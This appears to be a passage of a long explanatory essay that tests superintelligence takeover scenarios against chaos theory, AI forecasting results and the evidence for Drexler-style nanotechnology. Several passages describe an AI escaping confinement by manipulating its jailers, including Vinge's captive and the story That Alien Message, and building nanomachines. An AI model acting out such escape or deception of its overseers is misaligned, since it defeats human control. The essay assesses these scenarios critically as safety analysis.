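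Heninger and Johnson conclude in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that some skills have a ceiling that no intelligence can pass. They use three games as examples. Noughts and crosses is so easy that people already play it perfectly. In chess, the best humans are well below the ceiling, and computers have outplayed them since 1997. Planning several bounces ahead in pinball is too hard for anyone to do well, so a superintelligence would have little advantage.

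The human brain may be partly chaotic, like pinball. Researchers have seen chaotic behaviour in single neurons, small networks of neurons and sense organs, although the same cells can behave regularly in other conditions. Where neurons are chaotic, small errors typically grow about 2.7-fold in less than a second. AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second. But by the formula above, a copy accurate to one part in a hundred million would match the original for about 18 of these growth periods, which could be several seconds and is still far too short for planning a conversation word by word.

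No one knows whether chaos in individual cells changes what a person decides to do. People predict each other quite well in ordinary life. For example, a friend who agrees to come to dinner usually turns up. AI Impacts accepts this, and suggests that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic at such times, or that their chaos may have stable averages. Heninger and Johnson therefore claim only that some aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable to any mind, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder.

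The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue, in work summarised by AI Impacts, that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction works, and less with long-term ones, where even the best planners rely on rules of thumb. As evidence they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might do no better than a human chief executive who used AI advisers for short-term tasks.

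The Swedish data have a simpler explanation. Chief executives and politicians need charisma as well as intelligence, and if few candidates have a lot of both, the people who get these jobs will be less intelligent on average than those chosen for intelligence alone. The data also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it. AI Impacts adds that finding good rules of thumb is difficult. It thinks Barak and Edelman have shown that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

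### Controlling what nobody can predict

Good pinball players get high scores on real machines despite the chaos by catching the ball on a flipper, holding it still, and then aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. AI Impacts describes this technique and takes it as a sign that chaos limits what players can do. Critics of its argument conclude instead that if players can keep the ball out of the unpredictable part of the board, a calculation about that part does not limit their scores.

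Control can also substitute for prediction. Suppose a player had a camera that located the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet that could nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next disc, where the player could measure and correct it. The player would need to predict only one bounce ahead to keep the ball between the discs indefinitely. People balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will be leaning in a minute, but they keep it upright with small, quick movements. Engineers similarly use fast feedback to hold the turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors.

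This kind of control works only while the controller can keep measuring and intervening. AI Impacts points out that anyone trying to steer the weather by seeding clouds would have to adjust the seeding every day. A superintelligence that relied on constant corrections would likewise need continued access to whatever it was controlling, and each intervention would give people another chance to notice and push back.

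Many plans need neither long-range prediction nor constant control. A bridge engineer doesn't need to know how hard the wind will blow on a given day in 2060, only the strongest gust the bridge is likely to meet. Someone who wanted a high score at pinball could open the machine and change the counter, without predicting or controlling the ball's path.

The chaos argument also fails to establish a general limit on planning, because people have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon despite living among the same chaotic systems. A sceptic who claims that a superintelligence could not do much better than people would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting.

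Chaos does rule out some stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, a confined AI says something that makes a person use a slightly different tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with nanofactories. No mind could choose a remark to bring about a particular consequence months later, even though one remark can have enormous consequences.

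The same objection does not apply to Vinge's captive, who offers its jailers helpful advice until it is free, because it can see how they respond and change its advice. Nor does the objection refute the claim that a superintelligence could design molecular machinery, because a designer can choose parts that behave the same way every time, if chemistry provides them. A plan that depends on how particular people will behave over several months is plausible only if it allows for them to behave differently than predicted.

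### AI systems as forecasters

There might also be little room to improve on human forecasts of world events. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. They think the best humans are already near the limit set by "irreducible error", the part of any outcome that is due to chance.

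AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, or nearly so. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuously updated set of questions. For the top system, built by the start-up Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time, but this does not prove that they are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

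Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, although they do better in teams. The institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

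Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were almost perfectly correlated with those prices (0.994). Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 ForecastBench forecasters and found that none had demonstrably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. They may therefore have performed equally well on these questions partly because both stayed near the same price.

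The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by hiding its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. In early 2026 it compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the best AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team scored 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every AI system.

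On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours, and it beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. At the start of July, forecasters on Metaculus had given AI a 15% chance of winning that cup.

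The result is not conclusive, because luck matters in a contest of about fifty questions and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. The questions also covered only four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of forecast on which AI is still unproven, including forecasts about the distant future and about what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on "what if" questions than on ordinary ones.

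### How much room is left above the best humans?

The computer scientist Daniel Reeves argues in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that there is very little room to forecast better than the best humans. In 2010 he and several colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets were only slightly more accurate. Reeves thinks most questions people care about are like next month's weather, where a simple rule captures nearly everything anyone can know. He expects AI to become slightly better than the best humans at forecasting and far better at most other things. He limits this prediction to the next couple of years and concedes that an actual superintelligence might be different.

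In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives AI about a 70% chance of far surpassing the best human forecasters. He says Reeves chose unusually unpredictable subjects. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch a game with a known result. The gain from using a market was also larger than it sounds, at half the gain from knowing the two teams' records.

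Reeves and his colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They looked separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records, where the result should have been easier to predict. The market's typical error in predicting the margin was 13.0 points and the simple model's was 13.5, so the market's advantage was still small.

Alexander's better evidence comes from geopolitics. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In Reeves's sports data, prediction markets improved on the 50% guess by about 0.04, while for geopolitical questions Metaculus's professionals improve on it by about 0.13. World events are therefore a good deal more predictable than football, although some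 of the difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, also suggests that skill matters. Superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If those events had been as chaotic as pinball, predicting them five times as far ahead would have required enormously better information. The ordinary forecasters must have been missing knowable things, but the study cannot show whether superforecasters are missing much too.

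Astral Codex Ten uses three analogies to estimate the upper limit on forecasting ability. On the scale it adopts, average people score 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. The last column below shows the average probability the best possible AI would have given to events that later happened and that a prediction market had put at 50%.

| If AI's final lead over the best humans matches | Best possible score | Average probability |
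|---|---|---|
| The lead of prediction markets over simple models in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, a top forecasting team, over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| The lead of chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that these are rough guesses, and forecasting may not resemble chess. The averages also make the gains look smaller than they are. Suppose a well-calibrated AI says 64% for half of these questions and 36% for the other half. Of the events that happen, 64% will be ones it rated at 64%, so the average probability it gave them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. An AI at the bottom of Alexander's range could therefore be right to disagree with the market by 14 percentage points on every question.

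Even so, the two men disagree less than their headlines suggest. Reeves's "slightly superhuman" might well describe the first row of the table, and in every row the best possible AI remains unsure about most of these events. The September cup fits both views, because both men expect AI to do slightly better than the best humans. They disagree about whether it will then level off, which Alexander expects to be clear by about 2028.

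Some signs suggest that today's AI systems have not reached their limit. In Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen says that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But AI systems still fail to open some web pages that people can read, and they are sometimes overconfident. Fixing those faults should improve their forecasts, but it can't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible.

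If AI does level off at forecasting, people will draw different conclusions about its other abilities. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a similar ceiling in persuading people to act against their own interests. Reeves thinks forecasting is an exception, and compares the argument to saying that superintelligence will not matter because it cannot win more often at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. Reeves is more convincing where an AI can act as well as predict, because an AI trying to bring something about could respond to each surprise as it came, while a tournament forecaster has to name a probability and wait.

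## Is the nanotechnology in these scenarios physically possible?

The idea of machinery that builds by positioning molecules comes from the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) argued that once chemists could design proteins, they could use them to make molecular machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions. He called such a device an assembler in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he also warned that self-copying assemblers would threaten life on Earth. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes his claim that assemblers would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern".

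### How the machinery would work

Drexler made the technical case in a 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he published the next year as *Nanosystems*. The first half of the book covers the physics, including vibration, errors, damage and wasted energy. The second half uses that physics to design moving parts and larger systems.

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random. Most collisions cause no reaction, and chemists choose conditions under which the reactions that do happen mostly give the right product. In mechanosynthesis, a tool pushes a reactive molecule into a chosen position and keeps it away from everything else it might react with.

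Small machines would also be fast. A part of length *L* that moves at speed *v* can repeat its motion about

f = v / L

times a second. An arm a metre long that moves at a metre a second makes one stroke a second, and an arm a micron long moving at the same speed makes a million. If each stroke handles a load in proportion to the arm's size, a kilogram of tiny arms does a million times as much work as a kilogram of large ones.

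The main difficulty is heat, which makes every small object shake. If *k* is the stiffness of the arm, *T* the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> Boltzmann's constant, the typical displacement of the arm's tip is

x = √(k<sub>B</sub>T / k)

At room temperature, heat moves the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm could target one without hitting the next. The tip of an arm a hundred times floppier would move by 0.2 nanometres and often miss the intended atom. Drexler and his followers therefore wanted to build with diamond or something like it. Cooling the arm also helps. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the formula gives about a ninth of the movement at room temperature.

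By 2003 Drexler's design had changed to a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and arms of various sizes, and it no longer included roaming machines that copy themselves. People can supply a factory with purified chemicals and electricity, but the machines in Yudkowsky's scenario have to run on sunlight and air. Even a convincing design for the factory would therefore leave much of that scenario unsupported.

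### What a design analysis can show

Engineers sometimes analyse machines that nobody can yet build. Drexler compares his work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic theory of space rockets, 54 years before one put a satellite into orbit. But engineers have also analysed "space elevators", cables from the ground into orbit, which would need a material far stronger than any that industry can make in bulk.

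An analysis of this kind can show that a machine would work if the parts were available. It can be wrong if it omits an important effect, and Drexler had limited ways to check for this in 1991 because computers could accurately simulate only small groups of atoms. The analysis also doesn't show how to make the first parts. For example, a computer model may show that a molecular gear would hold together without identifying a series of reactions that would produce one.

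### The Drexler–Smalley debate

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon. He said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into nanotechnology. But in his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's robots would never arrive.

Finney (2001) copied the main passages of the article into an email to a discussion list. Smalley's starting point was that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, as well as on the two it joins. A robot arm inserting one atom would therefore have to control the neighbouring atoms too, which he thought would take an extra arm for each of them. He raised two objections:

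- **Fat fingers.** The arms are themselves made of atoms, and there isn't room for all of them in a space about a nanometre across.
- **Sticky fingers.** An atom that bonds to the arm well enough for the arm to carry it will often refuse to let go in the right place.

Drexler answered in an open letter, the first of four in an exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He accused Smalley of attacking a proposal that nobody had made. His assemblers would position reactive molecules rather than individual atoms and would need no fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes need none.

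Smalley replied that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, because they contain more atoms to control. He agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they work only in water and so cannot make anything that water would destroy. Living things have never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Smalley asked Drexler whether he had in mind some enzyme-like chemistry that works without water and, if so, what it was.

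In the third letter Drexler described the desktop factory, which would contain no enzymes. He argued that atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so nothing else has to hold them. Unwanted reactions would be rare because the machinery would keep molecules apart until they were meant to react. He expected that each device, if the molecules were well chosen, would carry out about a million reactions a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. Engineers would get there by first building machines that work in liquid and then using them to make better ones.

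Smalley still disagreed. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will react, but usually not in the way you want, because the desired reaction requires all their atoms to move along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

Smalley was wrong about water, since chemists had shown by the 1980s that some enzymes keep working in organic solvents with hardly any of it. In 2004 Drexler wrote, in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would defend that argument. Smalley's point about the short list was much stronger. Drexler had calculations suggesting that suitable reactions existed, but neither man could point to an experiment in which a tool had built anything this way.

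Most scientists seem to have sided with Smalley. In *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism*, the physicist Richard Jones quotes Don Eigler, who spelled out IBM's initials with 35 xenon atoms in 1989. Eigler said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". His remark is good evidence of Drexler's reputation, but it doesn't identify an error in *Nanosystems*.

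### The 2006 assessment

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and he got something close to one. Two days after the exchange appeared, a new American law called for a study of whether manufacturers could use molecular self-assembly, in which parts arrange themselves. The study committee chose to consider Drexler's kind of manufacturing too.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) finds that self-assembly works for materials and for fairly simple devices, but has no way of correcting mistakes. If each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *p*, the share of products without a single error is

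Y = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, about 90% of products that take a hundred steps will be perfect, but fewer than one in 20,000 of those that take ten thousand steps will be. Complex products therefore need machinery that prevents or repairs errors, like the machinery in cells.

The committee accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, and it did not say that his factories were impossible. It found the arguments hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It concluded that the speed, error rate and energy efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

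Both sides could find some support in this. The committee's agnosticism was better founded than the general claim that nobody can know what a superintelligence could do, because the committee identified the missing evidence and said how to get it.

### Ten months on diamond

One group was already planning such experiments. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had worked on the theory of Drexler's proposals, founded the Nanofactory Collaboration to build a nanofactory out of diamondoid. The computational physicist titotal (2023) investigated what became of the collaboration in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. Most chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the smallest of which is adamantane. The collaboration also used the word for almost any very stiff material, including sapphire, although its research concentrated on diamond.

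Nearly all of the project's publications were theoretical. One, which titotal examines in detail, simulated the most basic building step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was made of diamondoid cages, with two atoms of germanium or silicon holding the carbon pair.

Chemists measure energies on this scale in electronvolts (eV). Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 eV, and the typical energy of heat at room temperature is about 0.026 eV. In the simulation, lowering the tool released about 3 eV as the carbon pair bonded to the diamond, so this step would happen readily. Removing the tool was harder because it required overcoming an energy barrier of about 5 eV.

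Pulling on the tool could supply that much energy, but the carbon pair was then attached at both ends. The pair needed less energy to come away with the tool than to stay on the diamond, which is an example of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. In simulations, the carbon failed to stay on the surface in four out of five attempts with the germanium tool and in every attempt with the silicon tool.

A later paper reported that in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool left the carbon behind every time. titotal finds it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy state, but does not claim the expertise to rule it out. The outcome depends on which bond breaks first as the tool pulls back, as well as on the energies of the final states. Simulations had disagreed about the simplest step, which made an experiment more necessary.

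The experimenter was Philip Moriarty, a sceptical physicist at the University of Nottingham. In a 2004 debate he had called even this basic reaction close to impossible in practice. He said he had lost count of the experiments ruined when a molecule stuck permanently to the tip of his microscope. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him complaining that nobody had even pulled a hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. He still agreed to try. In August 2008 the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that he had won a five-year British government grant of £1.53 million, about $3 million.

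Moriarty told titotal that his group's ten months of work on diamond produced only a few blurred images. Experimenters on silicon can repair a damaged microscope tip by pressing it into the surface, and can clean the surface by heating it to about 1,200°C. Diamond is too hard for this kind of tip repair, so each time the tip lost its shape, the group had to move it to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also hard to prepare. The group switched to silicon and used a tip to flip pairs of atoms on the surface from one position to another.

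The work stopped because the experimenters couldn't see the surface well enough to know whether a tool had worked. None of the calculations about which tool would best release its carbon had dealt with this problem.

The collaboration had published a schedule. A plan on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, put a simple desktop nanofactory in year 16 of a roughly $900 million programme. The timeline that titotal reproduces gives dates for the later stages.

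| Planned step | Planned date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place carbon on diamond under positional control | Within the first five years | Nobody has reported doing it |
| Build complex structures by program, many at once | 2023 | Researchers have placed up to nine carbon pairs on silicon, one at a time |
| Sell working nanofactories | 2030 | No prototype exists |

This is a poor record, but not quite a fair test of the schedule, which depended on money that never arrived. The planners had also warned that the work could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much. The first milestone is better evidence. It was expected to cost about $5 million over five years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation page. Moriarty had a grant of the same order and gave up on diamond within a year, for a practical reason that more money might not have fixed.

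### Carbon on silicon

This line of research had moved into a company by the time titotal judged it "fairly dead" in 2023, having found hardly any mention of it after 2013. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Nanofactory Corporation was working on diamondoid nanotechnology by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. A CBN employee explains in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that patent applications had replaced journal articles. Freitas and Merkle are among the inventors on one of the patents, *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*.

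The company began publishing experiments in August 2025. That December, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) introduced the company's main method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures the tiny current between them. Experimenters seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. The company's researchers reversed this setup. They scattered tall molecules over a flat piece of silicon and moved a probe above it that ended in a small flat area of silicon crystal. Each molecule served as a tip whose structure they knew, and the flat end of the probe was the surface to build on.

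The same molecules are the tools. Each is an adamantane cage with three legs that grip the surface, a germanium atom at the top, and a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, by Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), describes how they place one pair:

1. The building site starts with a coating of hydrogen. A voltage removes two hydrogen atoms, which leaves two reactive spots.
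2. Away from the site, another voltage strips the iodine from the tool and exposes the carbon.
3. The researchers line up the tool with the two spots and switch the voltage off, so that only mechanical force drives the reaction.
4. They bring the surfaces together and pull them apart, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time, until the image changes.
5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

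The team placed the first carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and a second pair beside it in 71 of 73. They also added carbon to pairs already in place to make chains of four atoms, and the hardest step worked in 27 of 32 attempts. Their largest pattern is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They did all of this in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. The bond strengths help to explain why. When the tool pulls back, nearly equal bonds hold the carbon pair to germanium on one side (5.21 eV) and silicon on the other (5.18 eV). Sometimes neither bond breaks and the tool tears a silicon atom out of the surface instead, because the bonds holding that atom are only about half as strong and can break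 one at a time.

The researchers then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of that bond to 5.49 eV, and also shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees. (With no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%.)

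These results refute the strongest form of Smalley's argument. The tools worked without water or extra fingers to control neighbouring atoms. They moved in and out along a single line, the kind of simple motion he said could not produce precise chemistry. The stickiness he described is real, but designers can control it by choosing which bond is weakest. But researchers have so far shown that very few reactions work: removing hydrogen, carbon or silicon, and adding pairs of carbon atoms to silicon or to carbon already there.

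These experiments are very far from a working machine. *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic overview, stresses that the company has not built an assembler. A solid object the size of the smallest photosynthetic bacteria contains roughly ten billion atoms. Placing one atom a minute, building it would take about 19,000 years. At the million a second that Drexler expected, it would take less than three hours, but no experiment has come anywhere near that rate.

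Errors would also have to become far rarer. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, nine steps in a row will succeed about half the time, but a hundred in a row will succeed only about once in 1,400 tries. The researchers can inspect their work after each step, and Blue and colleagues sometimes removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left behind. Machines making billions of placements would need to do the same automatically, with sensors small enough to fit inside them.

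Other researchers build molecular devices from DNA, which is closer to the protein-based route Drexler proposed in 1981. In DNA origami, short strands pull a long one into a planned shape as the mixture cools. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) lists new design rules that make the folding faster and more reliable, and a computational method for planning structures about a micron across. In one earlier experiment, folded DNA carried a drug to tumours in mice. Billions of DNA structures form at once in a test tube, which mechanosynthesis can't match, but they are soft and don't copy themselves without laboratory help.

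### What living cells prove

The algae in Yudkowsky's quiz show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but not that anyone could build such machines from stiff, dry, diamond-like parts, or that machines built this way would outcompete life.

Yudkowsky's case for diamond-like machines rests on the strength of chemical bonds. Strong covalent bonds join the links of a protein's chain, but the chain is held in its folded shape by much weaker forces, which he compares to static cling. Breaking a hydrogen bond takes around 0.2 eV, compared with 3.6 eV for a bond between two carbon atoms. Diamond has strong bonds in every direction. He concludes that machines built like diamond could be far tougher than cells, and that evolution never produced them because it works by small changes. A small mutation can slightly alter a loosely folded protein and leave it working, but a rigid structure allows few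 such intermediate steps. He gives freely rotating wheels as an example of something very hard for evolution to produce.

Engineers have built many things that evolution never produced, such as jet engines and silicon chips, so the absence of diamond bacteria in nature does not show that they are impossible. The wheel is not a good example of this, since many bacteria swim using a rotary motor and nearly all cells use another to make their chemical fuel.

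Critics reply that "static cling" is a misleading description of proteins, because covalent bonds run the whole length of the chain and often link one fold to another. Heat can unfold a protein, but many proteins refold when they cool. Flexibility is also useful, since enzymes change shape to grip a molecule, help it react and release the product. Diamond is stronger than protein, but a self-copying machine needs other properties besides strength.

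Chemical critics of "grey goo", Drexler's name for runaway self-copying machines, raise more specific objections:

- Machinery that places carbon on diamond has to use very reactive molecules, which would attack air, water or any enzyme nearby. It therefore needs a near-perfect vacuum. A machine living in the open would have to take in raw materials without letting air leak in, and pumping the leaks out would cost a lot of energy.
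- Nobody knows a way to take carbon atoms off diamond again at ordinary temperatures, so a machine sealed in a diamond shell would have trouble growing or dividing.
- At very small sizes surfaces stick together strongly, and without liquid between them loose parts would clump.
- Selective chemistry needs flexible molecules like enzymes, and at room temperature these shake too much for a rigid arm to place anything accurately. A designer who includes enzymes also needs the machinery to make them, and ends up with something very like a cell.

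The last of these is too strong as a general claim, since the experiments on silicon produced selective reactions with a stiff tool and no enzymes. But the researchers worked in extreme cold and a high vacuum, using molecules that chemists had made in advance and a microscope many millions of times larger than the site it worked on. The need for these conditions fits the objection about vacuum, and the experiments leave open whether the same reactions would be reliable in a warm machine a micron across. The objection about clumping applies to loose parts, but Drexler's designs hold parts in bearings and on conveyors.

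The minimum energy needed is not an obstacle. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 4.1 eV per carbon atom, slightly less than the 4.8 eV a plant must store for each carbon atom it puts into sugar. A real machine would use more because it would waste energy on pumping, moving parts and correcting errors, and nobody can calculate how much without a complete design.

Drexler's nanofactory avoids several of these objections. It can stay in one place behind thick walls, with pumps, a power supply and purified chemicals from outside, and it doesn't have to outgrow bacteria. Some defenders of molecular nanotechnology also suggest that modified living cells could do the copying while dry machinery makes the products that cells can't.

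Mechanosynthesis is physically possible, because researchers have done it. A nanofactory breaks no known physical law, but it depends on speeds, error rates and a range of reactions that nobody has demonstrated. The free-living diamond machine in Yudkowsky's scenario needs all of those and must also keep a vacuum inside itself, feed on air and open its own shell to reproduce. Nobody has published a design showing how it would do this, or shown by calculation that it couldn't.

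## Could a superintelligence develop it quickly?

Before a superintelligence could build a nanofactory, it would have to find out which reactions to use and how fast and reliably they could run. It could work out some of this from what scientists already know. The rest would require physical tests, an experimental bottleneck that faster thinking could not remove. Estimates of how long the work would take range from weeks to decades, largely because people disagree about how far thinking can replace experiment.

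### Learning from little evidence

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argued that a good enough reasoner needs surprisingly little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a binary message that stops after about a month and a half, or 4.2 million bits. People eventually realise that the message is a picture of another universe, like a single frame of a film. They spend the ten years until the next frame arrives working out what laws of physics could produce the first. By the fifth frame, their theory predicts almost exactly what they will see.

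Much later, they talk the senders, who think far more slowly, into giving them internet access, and then get the senders' laboratories to make the ingredients for nanomachines. Half a billion years pass for the people in three of the senders' days. At that ratio, a week's wait for a laboratory would give them more than a billion years to think.

In the story, people stand in for the superintelligence. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He accepts a limit, since nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks the limit is far above anything people have achieved.

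The arithmetic behind this is simple. To pick out one of *N* equally likely possibilities, an observer needs at least

log₂ N

bits. Twenty bits are enough for about a million possibilities and forty for about a trillion, while one uncompressed webcam picture contains several million bits.

However, a yes-or-no observation supplies a full bit only if both results seemed equally likely beforehand. If the observer gave one result a probability of *p*, the average amount of information is

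H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is only 0.08 bits for a result the observer was 99% sure of. titotal makes the same point in an essay on the falling apple. Once a few frames suggest that the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 21 is almost completely predictable, so seeing it teaches the observer almost nothing.

Some data cannot separate two theories at all. When new evidence arrives, the odds between theories A and B change like this:

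new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true)

If both theories predict the same pictures, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay the same. A better reasoner can calculate the fraction more accurately but cannot change it.

titotal argues that a webcam leaves most theories of gravity in this position. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, including two apples. For 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. In 1798 Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate hanging balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.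 Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took even finer measurements, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

Many other explanations fit a falling apple. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. The pictures in titotal's essay were computer graphics made with code that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

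Part of this disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. He wrote that general relativity would be under consideration, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", whereas titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would think it fairly likely. The weaker claim is plausible. Einstein started from the fact that gravity feels the same as being in an accelerating spaceship, and a mind that had noticed this might well come up with his theory. Yudkowsky's defenders add that a short computer program can simulate relativity, and that few programs as short would fit a video. But a program in which things just accelerate downwards is even shorter and fits three frames equally well. Having the right theory among several hypotheses is also of limited use for engineering, which requires knowing which one is true.

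titotal concedes that no real AI would have so little to work with. One with internet access could read about general relativity in an encyclopaedia.

### From known laws to working molecules

Physicists have known the main law that governs chemistry, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926, but solving it exactly is hopeless for all but the smallest systems. Suppose a computer divides space into *K* points in each direction and has to follow *N* electrons. Because the electrons all affect one another, a full description needs about

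K³ᴺ

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. With only ten points in each direction, describing them takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists therefore use approximations, which give up some accuracy for speed. The running time of one common method grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and that of a more accurate one roughly as the fourth power. If the common method takes 1 minute for 100 electrons, it will take about two years for 10,000. If the more accurate method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it will take about 19,000 years for 10,000. In a test published in 2006, a version of the more accurate method still missed diamond's band gap, a basic electrical property, by about 8%.

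Small errors in energy matter a great deal because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier *E* that it has to cross:

rate ∝ exp(−E / k<sub>B</sub>T)

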